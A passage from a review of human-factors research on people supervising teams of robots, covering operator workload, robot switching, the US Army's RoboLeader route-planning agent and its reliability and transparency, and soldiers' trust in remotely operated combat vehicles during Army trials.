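These limits probably differ from Trouvain and Wolf's because the tasks differ. An inspection that cannot start until the operator looks has no neglect time once the robot arrives. A searching robot can keep exploring while it waits, although it may drive past a victim. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, reviewed 35 non-military studies of one person with several robots, mostly in search and rescue, and found that few had looked for the point where more robots stop helping. They report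 two proposed limits, nine robots and a plateau at six.

Lee and colleagues also separated the job into its parts to find out which one limits the number of robots. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, conclude that it is exploration (navigation), and that designers should automate this before victim recognition. The fence patrol results are consistent with this, since one person could watch the cameras of five robots but somebody else would have had to drive them. This also supports using a software agent to plan routes, which the next section examines with four and eight robots.

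### Two people and 24 robots

Two people can share a group of robots that is too large for one person to manage. In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2014), Gao, Cummings and Solovey had 24 pairs of people, mostly strangers to each other, search a simulated disaster area with 24 robots per pair. The robots explored by themselves while the operators looked for victims in small video pictures, steered a robot closer if necessary, and marked each victim on a map. In half of the pairs, each person had 12 robots, while in the other half, both people could see and control all 24.

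Sharing made no significant difference to the number of victims that pairs found or missed, or to their errors. But people who shared the robots rated their workload lower, especially effort and frustration. The partner with the higher workload also reported less of it in sharing pairs than in other pairs, which suggests that partners took over some of each other's work. Sharing pairs talked for about three minutes per 25-minute session, compared with under one minute for the others. Among sharing pairs, those that talked more made fewer errors, although this may be because careful people talk more.

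Operators still steered robots by hand, even though the robots could drive themselves. People with 12 robots each spent 1,167 seconds of the 1,500-second session teleoperating, and those who shared robots spent 1,055. If these figures are per person, as they appear to be, people steered one robot by hand for at least 70% of the session while the others explored with little supervision. People with 12 robots each took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim after it first appeared on one of their cameras.

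Since every pair had 24 robots, the experiment cannot show whether 12 per person is too many. The long delays suggest that some people would have found victims sooner with fewer robots.

### Switching between robots

An operator who turns to another robot has to recall where it is and what it was doing. In laboratory studies, people consistently respond more slowly and make more errors just after switching tasks, though these effects may be smaller if they can prepare for the switch. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Squire and colleagues in which switching slowed responses in a simulated robot game by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Three extra seconds per interaction would cut the fan-out in the example from 5 to 4.3.

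Operators can also miss what happens while they are looking elsewhere. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people watched a drone and a ground robot while detecting targets, planning routes and answering spoken messages. They rarely noticed when a target's icon moved on their map. Half of the icon movements happened when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed, and participants missed these most often. The other half happened while they were watching the drone. They also missed changes as they shifted their attention from the drone to the ground robot.

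Change blindness is the failure to notice that something in a scene has changed. People usually notice a change because movement catches the eye. If something flashes elsewhere at the same moment, or they are looking at another screen, they miss the movement and have to compare the new picture with their memory of the old one. An icon that has moved looks normal in its new place. An operator who returns to a robot after a minute may therefore plan its route around an enemy vehicle's old position.

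Alerts can help people notice when a robot has stopped. In another of the experiments by Goodrich and colleagues, 16 people did sums while guiding a simulated robot through a maze, where it occasionally got stuck. Without an alert, people took longer to notice that the robot had stopped when it followed waypoints than when they steered it themselves. A beep and a flashing icon removed this difference. An alert has to stand out without masking something else, since a flashing status bar hid the moving icons in the experiment with the map.

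Telling operators when to switch robots is harder. Gao and colleagues tested a prompt to switch that appeared after someone had spent 30 seconds on one robot. When people with 12 robots each could ignore the prompt, they took 88 seconds to mark a victim, compared with 103 seconds without it. When the software moved them to a randomly chosen robot five seconds after the prompt, they took 129 seconds. The forced switch probably interrupted people who were about to finish and made them work out what a new robot was doing. Neither version changed the number of victims that pairs of operators found.

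People who switch between robots often can still perform well. In an experiment by Wang and Lewis that Chen and colleagues describe, people searched a building with three robots. When the robots cooperated automatically, people switched between them more often and searched better than when they controlled the robots by hand. They also had more free time before a given robot needed them again. In a study by Riley and Strater, people who ran two robots through a maze in parallel drove better and reported less workload than people who ran them one after the other, though they were slightly less aware of the situation.

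### Drones and ground robots together

A drone shows the whole area from above, and a ground robot shows what is behind a wall. Combining the two views is hard because the operator has to work out which object in one picture matches which object in the other.

People may avoid this work by using only one of the vehicles. In a 2008 simulation of an Army command vehicle, participants had to mark targets with a self-flying drone, a self-driving ground robot, a teleoperated ground robot, or all three. Chen and colleagues report that participants with all three relied on the drone and tended to ignore the self-driving ground robot, although it was as effective as the drone. In another Army-sponsored study, people preferred drones even when they performed better with ground robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that people generally prefer the view from above.

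Ignoring an equally good vehicle can be sensible because it avoids the effort of switching. It becomes a problem when the ground robot can see something the drone can't, such as the inside of a building, or when the operator has lost the drone. People also don't always prefer the overhead picture. In an experiment by Thomas and Wickens, people concentrated on a ground-level view and missed information in the overhead one. People may pay attention to whichever picture is more striking.

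In *Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance*, Huang, Alqatami and Zhang (2024) had 16 students at Tsinghua University search simulated six-room houses for coloured cubes. The students used one or two drones and one or two ground robots, which they sent from place to place with mouse clicks. Adding vehicles of both kinds did not help them. They identified more than 90% of the cubes correctly with every combination.

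| Search for eight cubes | One drone, one ground robot | Two drones, two ground robots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cubes identified correctly | 95% | 93% |
| Time to finish | 175 s | 210 s |
| Use made of the vehicles (1 = full use) | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 62.5 | 75.5 |

The differences in vehicle use and mental demand were statistically significant. The differences in search time were not, although Huang and colleagues conclude that extra vehicles lengthen the search. A six-room house may also give four vehicles too little to do. Olsen and Wood had the same problem when they started all their robots in one corner of the maze, because the leading robots left the others little to explore.

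### Real robots with and without an operator

The simulations above mostly left out problems that real robots have, such as falling over, losing radio contact and getting caught on fences. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, studied 16 missions modelled on the Subterranean Challenge. In that competition, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, teams of robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, drills and mannequins. The robots in the study belonged to an Australian team that tied for the top score in the 2021 final and came second on the tie-break.

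Four of the missions were hour-long cave runs that the team had done earlier, all with an operator. Operators steered the robots by hand for less than nine minutes in the four hours, which made the researchers wonder whether the robots needed them. The other 12 missions, each 30 minutes long, tested this at an outdoor site in Brisbane. Two operators, each with about 100 runs of experience, worked with three or four robots at a time, some tracked and some four-legged. In half of these missions the operator could direct the robots, and in the other half the operator could only watch them explore.

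| Six missions each | With an operator directing | Robots exploring alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,700 m² | 15,900 m² |
| Distance driven | 9.5 km | 8.3 km |
| Safety stops | 2 | 3 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |

Without an operator, the robots found 81 of the 96 objects, only nine fewer than with one, which suggests a very long neglect time on this kind of course. In one pair of runs, a narrow gap stopped the robots when they were alone, but the operator got them through it. In another pair, the robots alone found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the team with an operator. With six missions in each condition, a couple of difficult gaps could account for most of the nine-object difference.

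These robots also did not work entirely alone. Their software reported many false detections, so in both conditions an operator checked every report before submitting it. The robots drove themselves, as Wang, Hsu and colleagues recommend, but a person did most of the recognition.

Detections also had to wait for operators in the missions, which used real equipment. When operators directed the robots, they took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a new detection, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they only watched. They then took another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. Part of this gap may be because each operator directed the robots first, so they had already seen many of the objects when they watched the robots on the same course.

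Operators rated mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene than when they could not. They teleoperated for an average of about two minutes per mission, mostly to save time or get a robot through a difficult spot. One said that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". After watching the robots work alone, both operators said they would intervene less in future. One recalled an earlier cave run in which operators did not trust the robots, took control and rolled them over.

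One operator thought four robots would be the limit for a half-hour run on a course of that size, and said nobody could manage four to six closely. Four is about half the best number in the victim-search simulations, although the operators of the real robots had far more practice. Both figures may be right for their tasks, because the Brisbane course had little room for more robots, and robots sometimes got in each other's way. The experiment did not test larger teams. A safety observer walked behind each robot and could stop it, and one operator said this made them worry less about the robots.

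## A software agent that plans the robots' routes

Research on robot search teams suggests automating navigation first. To do this, the US Army Research Laboratory built RoboLeader, a software agent, which is a program that takes in information and chooses actions towards a goal. RoboLeader plans routes for a team of ground robots, so the operator works with one program instead of instructing each robot. When a road is blocked, RoboLeader draws a new route on the operator's map, and the operator accepts or changes it. This is management by consent, level 5 on the ten-step scale of automation.

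### How RoboLeader finds a route

The robots follow planned routes through the streets of a town. *RoboLeader* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2010) lists three events that make the agent plan again: an area becomes blocked or hostile, an area needs an urgent search, or a robot breaks down.

If an area is blocked, RoboLeader checks whether any robot's route passes through it. For each affected robot, it picks a point on the route before the area and another beyond it, and looks for a path between them that stays close to the edge of the area. It then joins this detour to the old route, so the robot still covers most of the streets it was going to search. When a new area needs an urgent search, RoboLeader plans one path to that area and another from there to the robot's original destination.

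The program builds each path one junction at a time, always choosing the neighbouring junction closest to the destination in a straight line. This is quick, but it can miss the shortest route because the program considers only one junction ahead.

### Four or eight robots, with and without the agent

Chen and colleagues tested RoboLeader in a simulator with 30 people from the Orlando area, aged about 25 on average. Only half of them had the agent. Everyone ran one mission with four robots and one with eight, in balanced order. Each mission lasted up to about half an hour.

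Participants searched for ten armed insurgents and ten roadside bombs among civilians and friendly soldiers. The robots drove themselves but could not recognise targets. Their videos appeared as small pictures, which participants had to click to enlarge before they could identify anything. An obstacle or an intelligence report required a new route six times per mission. Participants without the agent had to notice the event and redraw the route themselves. The agent, RoboLeader, made no mistakes in this experiment.

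| Average result | Four robots, no agent | Four robots, agent | Eight robots, no agent | Eight robots, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, of 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Bombs found, of 10 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Situation awareness questions right, of 5 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 67.4 | 61.3 | 71.4 | 67.1 |

Missions took 20.7 minutes on average with the agent and 23.8 without it, a 13% reduction. These times exclude the time participants spent editing plans, according to the journal version of the study in the Army Research Laboratory's *Autonomous Systems* (2013). The reduction therefore came from more efficient routes. Some of it may have come from RoboLeader also sending robots that finished early to streets nobody had searched.

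The agent made no significant difference to the number of targets found, situation awareness or workload. Workload was about five points lower with the agent, but scores typically varied by about 16 points between people and each group had only 15 people, so the experiment would usually miss a true difference of five points.

Doubling the number of robots from four to eight had much clearer effects. Participants found about 12 of the 20 targets instead of 15, and answered about half as many awareness questions correctly. RoboLeader did not prevent either loss. It saved the operator six route changes per mission, but the operator still had to search video from eight robots. The advice to automate navigation first applies best when robots need frequent guidance, but these robots already drove themselves.

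Participants without the agent clicked on the video pictures significantly more often than those with it, especially when they had eight robots. Chen and colleagues described the behaviour of the group with the agent as complacency, although people who clicked more did not find significantly more targets.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011), in *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, tested versions of RoboLeader that made mistakes. Forty people, ten for each version, managed four robots and looked for ten insurgents. They also reset drifting gauges and answered a recorded question every 30 seconds. In one mission they saw about 600 civilians. The other added about 600 armed friendly soldiers, so a gun was no longer enough to identify an enemy.

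| Version of the agent | Events that needed a new route | Events for which it proposed one | Needless routes proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% reliable, false-alarm-prone | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 90% reliable, false-alarm-prone | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 60% reliable, miss-prone | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% reliable, miss-prone | 10 | 8 | 0 |

Participants could check a suggestion by glancing at the map, because every real event put an icon there and a false alarm did not. As with the gunner's alerts, only the miss-prone versions required constant watching, because the agent could miss icons that appeared on the map.

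The results fit this difference. People with a miss-prone agent found fewer insurgents and completed a smaller share of the necessary route changes, but they answered more of the situation awareness questions correctly. They seem to have learned more about the map by spending less time on the video. The pattern is similar to that for alerts in the gunner experiments, where misses did the most harm to the other task.

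However, the miss-prone groups also had twice as many real events to deal with. The Army Research Laboratory volume partly addresses this problem. People with the 60% miss-prone agent had to make eight route changes by hand and those with the 90% version only two, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the number of insurgents they found. Route editing itself may therefore not explain the poorer search. This evidence is weak because only ten people used each version, and both miss-prone groups still had more icons to watch for than the others.

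Raising the agent's reliability from 60% to 90% increased the share of route changes that people completed and lowered their workload, but had no clear effect on their search for insurgents. In a questionnaire, people reported trusting the two kinds of agent about equally, although they had to use them differently. Everyone had an agent, so the experiment cannot show whether a 60% reliable planner is worse than none.

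People who rated their attentional control as poor did worst when the agent missed many events. With the miss-prone version that was 60% reliable, they completed 60% of the route changes, compared with 73% for the others. With the 90% reliable version, both groups completed 76%. In the gunner experiment, people with high attentional control seemed to ignore some correct alerts from a false-alarm-prone aid. Their counterparts in the RoboLeader experiment did not, perhaps because they could check its advice with a glance at the same screen, while the gunners had to switch between screens. Designers may therefore be able to limit the harm from false alarms by making advice easy to check.

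### Trapping a moving truck

The first two experiments used fixed obstacles and areas. In a second report titled *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and Qu (2011) had operators trap a moving truck. A drone showed the truck's position on the map, and the operator had to block the road it was using with at least two of four ground robots. The operator also searched the robots' videos for insurgents.

The agent assigns robots to junctions where they could intercept the truck. It finds the roads the truck could escape on, calculates a path from every robot to every such junction, and sends the closest robot first. With four robots and four junctions, it compares 16 paths. It repeats the calculation as the truck moves.

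Twenty-eight people each tried four ways of working, in balanced order. In one, they planned everything by hand. In two others, they chose where each robot should end up and RoboLeader planned the route, once with and once without a display of bars that showed how well the truck was surrounded. In the most automated version, RoboLeader also proposed the end points, and the operator accepted or changed them.

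| Way of working | Trapped the truck within 20 minutes | Average time | Insurgents found | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All by hand | 63% | 14.2 min | 46% | 63.9 |
| Agent fills in routes | 96% | 8.9 min | 45% | 55.5 |
| Agent fills in routes, with bars | 86% | 10.7 min | 48% | 59.6 |
| Agent proposes everything | 86% | 9.7 min | 44% | 60.2 |

RoboLeader helped most in this experiment. People trapped the truck 89% of the time with some form of help from the agent, and their workload was significantly lower than when they planned by hand. The average times count every failure as 20 minutes. Among successful attempts, the differences in time were not significant, so the agent's clearest benefit was preventing failure.

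The three ways of working with the agent did not differ reliably. The 2011 report concluded that full automation was more effective than partial help, but the later journal analysis did not support this. Only one person failed when the agent filled in routes without the bars, possibly because choosing the end points kept people involved without overloading them. But the other two versions had only a few more failures, which could easily be chance.

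Operators also rejected or changed 47% of the routes in the most automated version, which was work the automation was supposed to save. This did not make them significantly better or worse at trapping the truck. The researchers think flaws in the agent's planning may explain the high figure, in which case the operators were right to intervene. But if many of the changes were unnecessary, the operators used attention that they could have given to the insurgents, more than half of whom they missed.

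The truck moved at only about 5 km/h, and none of the participants had military experience. A faster truck would leave less time to correct a plan by hand, so the agent might help more, but a poor suggestion would also do more harm.

### A convoy commander with two robots

In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) gave the agent to thirty people who each played a vehicle commander in a simulated town. The commander's crewed vehicle travelled in a convoy with a ground robot and a drone. Participants had to keep the three vehicles the right distance apart, change the route when a hazard appeared, and watch for armed civilians on 360-degree cameras.

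Each person ran three missions. In one, they did everything themselves. In the semi-autonomous mission, RoboLeader kept the vehicles spaced and the commander planned the route changes. In the fully autonomous mission, RoboLeader kept the spacing and also proposed new routes, but the commander still had to approve each one.

| Average result | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
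| Threats found | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| False reports of threats | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Situation awareness questions right | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
| Share of time looking at the map | 37% | 19% | 18% |
| Share of time looking at the centre of the forward camera view | 26% | 36% | 36% |

People found significantly more threats with either kind of help than without any. Almost all of this gain came from letting the agent handle the spacing, which had required constant attention. When the agent also proposed routes, workload fell further, but people did not find more threats. Situation awareness did not differ significantly.

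Eye tracking showed that with RoboLeader's help, people spent about half as much of their time looking at the map and more of it looking at the cameras, which supports the idea that the agent freed attention for the search. The eye data only partly match the workload ratings. People's pupils were smaller in missions with more automation, which suggests less effort, but their blink rate and the number of times their eyes settled on something were nearly the same in the two assisted missions. Wright and colleagues suggest that the lower workload rating for full autonomy may partly reflect boredom.

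### Who gained and who lost

Spatial ability affected how well people performed in all four experiments. The researchers measured it with two tests. In one, people had three minutes to judge whether the cubes in each of 21 pictured pairs could be the same cube rotated. The other had 32 questions about compass directions.

People with better spatial ability found more targets in the first three experiments, with or without help from the agent, probably because they searched more actively. Spatial ability correlated with the number of clicks on the video pictures at 0.45 in the first experiment and 0.33 in the experiment with unreliable advice. People with better spatial ability also kept up better when the agent missed events, completing 74% of route changes with the 60% miss-prone version, compared with 56% for people with lower scores. In the truck experiment they changed 54% of RoboLeader's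 proposed routes, compared with 41% for people with lower scores, but without a measurable benefit.

RoboLeader did little to close the gap between people with weaker and stronger spatial ability when it mainly proposed a few new routes. In that first experiment, people with weaker spatial ability seemed to benefit slightly less than the others, but the difference was not significant. RoboLeader helped them more in the convoy experiment. When people did everything by hand, those with lower scores on the compass test answered 57% of the awareness questions correctly, compared with 84% for the others. With RoboLeader's help, they did nearly as well as the others. The results may differ because keeping three vehicles spaced requires constant spatial judgement, while changing a route six times in half an hour does not.

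The convoy commanders with higher compass scores found the most threats in the semi-autonomous mission, but dropped to the level of the lower-scoring group when the agent also proposed routes. Wright and colleagues suggest that too much automation may have left skilled people disengaged. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. Each group had only 15 people, and the cube test showed no such pattern. The researchers also split people by attention and gaming experience, and with that many comparisons, one can appear important by chance.

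Corinna Lathan and Michael Tracey had people drive a robot through a maze in a 2002 experiment, and the results led them to propose choosing military robot operators by spatial ability. The RoboLeader results give this some support for jobs that consist mainly of searching video. They also suggest that, in jobs with a lot of routine spatial work, letting software do that work would be a cheaper alternative. None of these experiments compared selecting operators with training them.

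In the truck experiment, people who played video games at least weekly trapped the truck 70% of the time when they controlled the robots by hand, compared with 43% for those who played less often, though only eight of the 28 participants were infrequent players.

### Showing the agent's reasons

An operator who sees only a new route on a map has little basis for judging it. Transparency is how well the agent's display lets the operator understand what the agent is doing and why. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, a report on a robot that accompanies infantry, Boyce, Chen and colleagues argue that understanding an agent's reasoning can improve the operator's performance.

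Chen and colleagues at the laboratory had earlier proposed three levels of transparency, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For a proposed detour, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal and what it is doing | Taking the north road to the checkpoint |
| 2 | Its reasons | A burnt-out car blocks the main road |
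| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | Arrival four minutes later; north road probably clear |

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, ran two experiments with a similar convoy on agents that explain their reasons. RoboLeader proposed detours, and participants had to accept or reject them while watching for threats and following messages from their commander. Each participant worked under one of three conditions, which differed in how much of its reasoning RoboLeader revealed. The conditions therefore do not correspond one to one with the levels in the table.

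*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Automation Bias* reports that the agent was 66% reliable, making four good suggestions out of six. The researchers treated accepting a bad suggestion as the main sign of complacency.

In the first experiment, the map showed possible events only on the current route, and operators knew nothing about the proposed one. Operators accepted fewer bad suggestions when they could see the agent's reasons. But when the agent added ambiguous information, they became more complacent again, their performance fell, and their trust in the agent matched its real reliability less well.

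In the second experiment, the map also showed possible events on the proposed route. The agent's reasons then had little effect on complacency, presumably because people could compare the two routes for themselves. Ambiguous information still seemed harmful, since people performed worse and decided faster when they had it. Performance, trust and situation awareness also depended more on individual differences than in the first experiment.

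More explanation therefore did not always help. A reason is useful when it adds information that is not on the map and the operator knows what to conclude from it. For example, if a message adds that a report of enemy activity is six hours old, one operator may assume that the enemy has left, while another may assume that the enemy has had six hours to prepare an ambush. An operator who has too little time to decide which is more likely may accept the agent's proposal.

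The same detail can be useful when its meaning is clear. In Andersson and Othman's 2026 experiment on a ground robot's take-over requests, the age of the drone's picture would have shown people directly which camera to believe, although the experiment did not test reasons for a route.

It is uncertain how much explanations add to the operator's workload. A longer message takes time to read, but it may also save the operator from searching the map for the reason. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload*, the overall NASA-TLX scores contradicted the researchers' hypothesis about the effect of transparency. The Army has since extended the work to displays for vehicle crews, and *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2* (Perelman, Wright and colleagues, 2020) covers transparency in vehicle route planning.

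### Complacency or a sensible saving of effort?

Whether skipping a check is complacent depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose checking a proposed route takes five seconds and a bad route wastes ten minutes. If the agent is wrong once in 100 suggestions, accepting every route wastes an average of six seconds per suggestion, about the time a check takes. If it is wrong once in three, accepting every route wastes an average of 200 seconds per suggestion, so skipping the check is a mistake. Where a bad route could lead the robot into an ambush, checking is worthwhile even if the agent is wrong only once in 100 suggestions.

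By this standard, the word complacency fits the first RoboLeader experiment poorly. The agent's routes were always right, so participants lost nothing by accepting them. The clicks that became less frequent were for finding insurgents and bombs in the video, which RoboLeader did not do for them, rather than for checking routes. Fewer clicks would be a failing if people had assumed that the agent was doing the search, as students in the gunner experiments stopped looking for neutral targets that their cues did not cover. But people with the agent found as many targets as people without it.

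There are also simpler explanations for the missing clicks. Missions with the agent were 13% shorter, which left less time for clicking. When a robot met an obstacle, its video picture flashed, and people who had to plan the detour themselves may have enlarged the picture to see what was in the way. The 2010 report compares the number of clicks without separating the effects of these factors. The 2012 journal version leaves out the comparison between the groups and does not describe the participants as complacent.

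The convoy experiment has better evidence on what people attended to, because it recorded their eye movements. On average, people used the time RoboLeader saved them to watch the cameras, and they found more threats. The commanders most likely to have become complacent were those with strong compass scores, whose search got worse when the agent also proposed routes. But the average time spent on each camera was almost identical in the two assisted missions. If those commanders did disengage, they may have kept looking at the screen while paying less attention to it, which an eye tracker cannot easily detect.

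Accepting bad advice from an agent that is wrong a third of the time looks more like real complacency, but it can have other causes. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that operators may accept a suggestion because they know they have too little information to overrule it. That would often have been reasonable in the experiment that showed events only on the current route, since the agent was right more often than not. Operators can also accept bad advice because they misread the evidence, even after studying all of it.

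*The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* proposes using eye movements to tell why an operator accepted a bad route. An operator who never looked at the icons that contradict the route skipped the check. One who looked at them for several seconds probably misunderstood them or decided that the agent knew better. Operators who skip the check need fewer distractions or a prompt to look, while those who misread the icons need a clearer display or more training.

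Researchers could count how many targets crossed a video picture that the operator never enlarged, and measure how long each robot went unwatched. If people with the agent left more targets unseen this way but found as many overall, they were choosing better moments to look. Researchers could also vary the agent's error rate. Someone who is saving effort sensibly should check more often as errors become more common or more serious, while a complacent operator would check about as often as before.

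An agent that has been right for weeks is the hardest case to test. In the transparency experiments, about one in three of the agent's suggestions was bad, which regularly reminded participants to stay alert. An operator using a good planner in service would get almost no such reminders. An experiment would need hundreds of correct routes before the first bad one to reproduce this, and 200 routes would take nearly 17 hours at six route changes per half-hour mission.

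## Soldiers with robotic combat vehicles in US Army exercises

Soldiers testing armed robots on US Army ranges have dealt with lost radio links and jammed guns, which the operators in the RoboLeader experiments never faced because their robots were simulated. Most of these tests were for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, which the Army planned as a scout and escort for crewed armoured vehicles.

### Four robots at Fort Carson

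In the summer of 2020, twelve soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, spent about a month with four robots. The robots were M113s, an old type of armoured personnel carrier, converted to remote control and armed with machine guns. The soldiers controlled them from two modified Bradley fighting vehicles. Each Bradley carried two soldiers to run the vehicle itself, plus a driver and a gunner for each of two robots. According to *Robotic Combat Vehicles Display Next-gen Features* (Lacdan, 2020), the soldiers could control the robots from up to 2,000 metres away, but the range was shorter in dense forest.

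*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes how the four robot crews performed when they fired live ammunition on a range. The soldiers had trained in a simulator and then on the vehicles. Evaluators scored them by the Army's standard for crewed vehicles, which gives up to 100 points per engagement, depending on how quickly the crew deals with the targets. A crew needs 70 points to qualify.

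| Crew | Points in each of the seven engagements | Total, of 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100, 89, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 689 |
| 6 | 100, 85, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 685 |
| 4 | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 600 |
| 7 | 0, 5, 94, 0, 100, 100, 0 | 299 |

The paper gives crew 3's total as 684, but the crew's seven scores add up to 689, which fits the printed average. Three of the crews qualified on 20 of their 21 combined engagements. Crew 7, the least experienced, was slow to identify and destroy targets, although it scored 94 or more three times.

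The soldiers had a much lower opinion of the equipment than these scores would suggest. They rated their trust in the camera systems from 0 to 100 and their agreement with statements about the robot from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | Robot drivers | Robot gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the camera systems (0 to 100) | 25.9 | 50.6 |
| Robot is intelligent (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Robot is safe | 1.9 | 3.7 |
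| Robot is trustworthy | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Robot's autonomous capability | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Every rating of the robot is below 4, the neutral point. The drivers' ratings of trustworthiness average 1.57 with a standard deviation of 1.13, which fits seven answers of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The answers on autonomous capability fit six 1s and a 4, so nearly all the drivers' answers were the lowest possible. Four robots need only four drivers, so the seven answers probably mean that some soldiers answered more than once or changed seats.

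The drivers' ratings of the cameras varied more. Their standard deviation was 32.6, larger than the average, so a few drivers trusted the cameras a good deal and others hardly at all.

Public comments at the time were more favorable. *Manned-Unmanned Teaming Passes Experimental Muster*, published by the military communications association AFCEA, reports "mostly positive reviews" from Army officials and sergeants. Soldiers may describe new equipment more favorably in interviews than on questionnaires. They may also like the idea of sending a robot ahead but distrust the one they were given.

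### Why the crews shot well with robots they distrusted

The scores mostly measure gunnery, and the drivers gave the lowest ratings. Six of the seven engagements were defensive, which crews normally fight from a fixed position, so the range tested very little of what the drivers distrusted. A driver who thinks the robot will tip over on a slope can still park it where the gunner has a clear shot.

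Soldiers also avoided the functions they distrusted. Brewer and colleagues found that they did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology, even after substantial training. Crews that drive the robot manually don't need to trust its driving software. But drivers in a closed vehicle a kilometre away must use the cameras even if they distrust them, because they have no other view of the robot's surroundings.

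The soldiers had good reasons to drive the robots by hand. The Army limited the robots' speed in autonomous mode for safety, and the robots and vehicle displays had technical faults. The soldiers were also new to the equipment and could not always tell why something had failed. In discussions after the runs, they said they were unsure how reliable the equipment was.

Drivers also complained about what they could see. One sergeant told Lacdan that the cameras did not point downwards on steep slopes, so a driver could overturn the robot. An Army engineering director said that the sensors could not distinguish a puddle from a hole eight feet deep. Operators also had trouble with ditches on the simulated fence patrol.

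The automation for gunners was also incomplete. Roque reports in *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment* that the target-spotting software worked only while the robot was stationary, and that the system for steadying the gun over rough ground needed more work. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who led the effort, was much more impressed with the map that showed soldiers where their robots were.

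Distrust may also have spread within crews. Gunners rated the robot's autonomous capability only 2.0, although they never used the automatic driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners picked up this opinion from their drivers. If so, ratings from the same crew are not independent, and a dozen questionnaires provide less evidence than a dozen independent ones would.

Brewer and colleagues also transcribed four of the gunnery runs and used software to count types of words. Words about perceiving, such as "look" and "saw", made up 6 to 8% of what crews said, compared with 2.7% in ordinary speech and writing, but only about 4% in the run with the lowest score. They think this share could indicate how well a crew is working together. However, a crew that can't find its targets also has less to report, so the low share could be a result of poor gunnery rather than a cause of it.

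### What a trial without a comparison group can show

In the Fort Carson exercise, newly trained soldiers were able to hit targets with an armoured vehicle they controlled remotely from another vehicle, and the engineers got a list of faults to fix. These useful results could not have come from a laboratory, because nobody would have thought to simulate many of the faults.

The exercise cannot show whether a robot with a driver and a gunner fights better or worse than a crewed vehicle, because no crewed vehicles did the same course. The Army's qualifying score shows only whether a crew met the standard. The exercise also cannot show whether distrust hurt performance. Brewer and colleagues give trust ratings by role, not by crew, so a reader can't tell whether crew 7 trusted its robot less than the other crews did. Even if it did, its poor shooting could have caused the distrust.

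The cause of the low ratings is equally uncertain. Soldiers might have disliked these particular robots, or they might have disliked any equipment they had used for only a few weeks. Repeating the questionnaire after the engineers had fixed the faults would help separate these explanations. So would having each crew drive by hand on half its runs and use the automatic driving on the other half.

*Robotics Collaboration Army Technology Objective Capstone Soldier Experiment* (Alban, Cosenzo and colleagues, 2009) did compare ways of driving, in an earlier Army experiment. Thirteen soldiers at Fort Bliss, Texas, drove a four-wheeled robot along 3.3 kilometres of desert track from inside a moving vehicle. Each soldier drove the course twice in each of three modes. In one, they teleoperated the robot the whole way. In the other two, the robot drove itself and the soldier stepped in at obstacles,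 either by teleoperating or by dragging a marker that the robot followed.

| Average result | Teleoperation | Automatic, with teleoperation at obstacles | Automatic, with a marker at obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish the course | 16.7 min | 23.8 min | 24.5 min |
| Distance from the ideal line at obstacles | 1.2 m | 1.2 m | 2.3 m |
| Soldiers' rating of the driving method, of 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

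Teleoperation was the fastest, at about 12 km/h compared with 8 km/h for the other two control methods. Soldiers found the marker frustrating and described "fighting the bot". The drivers at Fort Carson may have been right to take the controls if their robots also went faster that way.

The Fort Bliss course favoured teleoperation. It included traffic cones too low for the robot's sensors to detect, so the soldiers had to watch for obstacles and intervene whichever mode they used. This may also be why automatic driving did not improve the soldiers' answers to questions about the situation, although it had improved the students' answers in the Army's reconnaissance simulation. The soldiers had only half a day of training, and all were tank crewmen who had learned to keep direct control of their vehicle. Alban and colleagues think this background made them less willing to trust the automation.

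All 13 soldiers said they would use both automatic driving and teleoperation in the field. They did not think one person could teleoperate the robot and do other jobs properly at the same time. The comparison therefore supports teleoperation on a short course full of obstacles when the driver has nothing else to do, but it is much weaker evidence about long journeys.

### The Wingman gunnery trials

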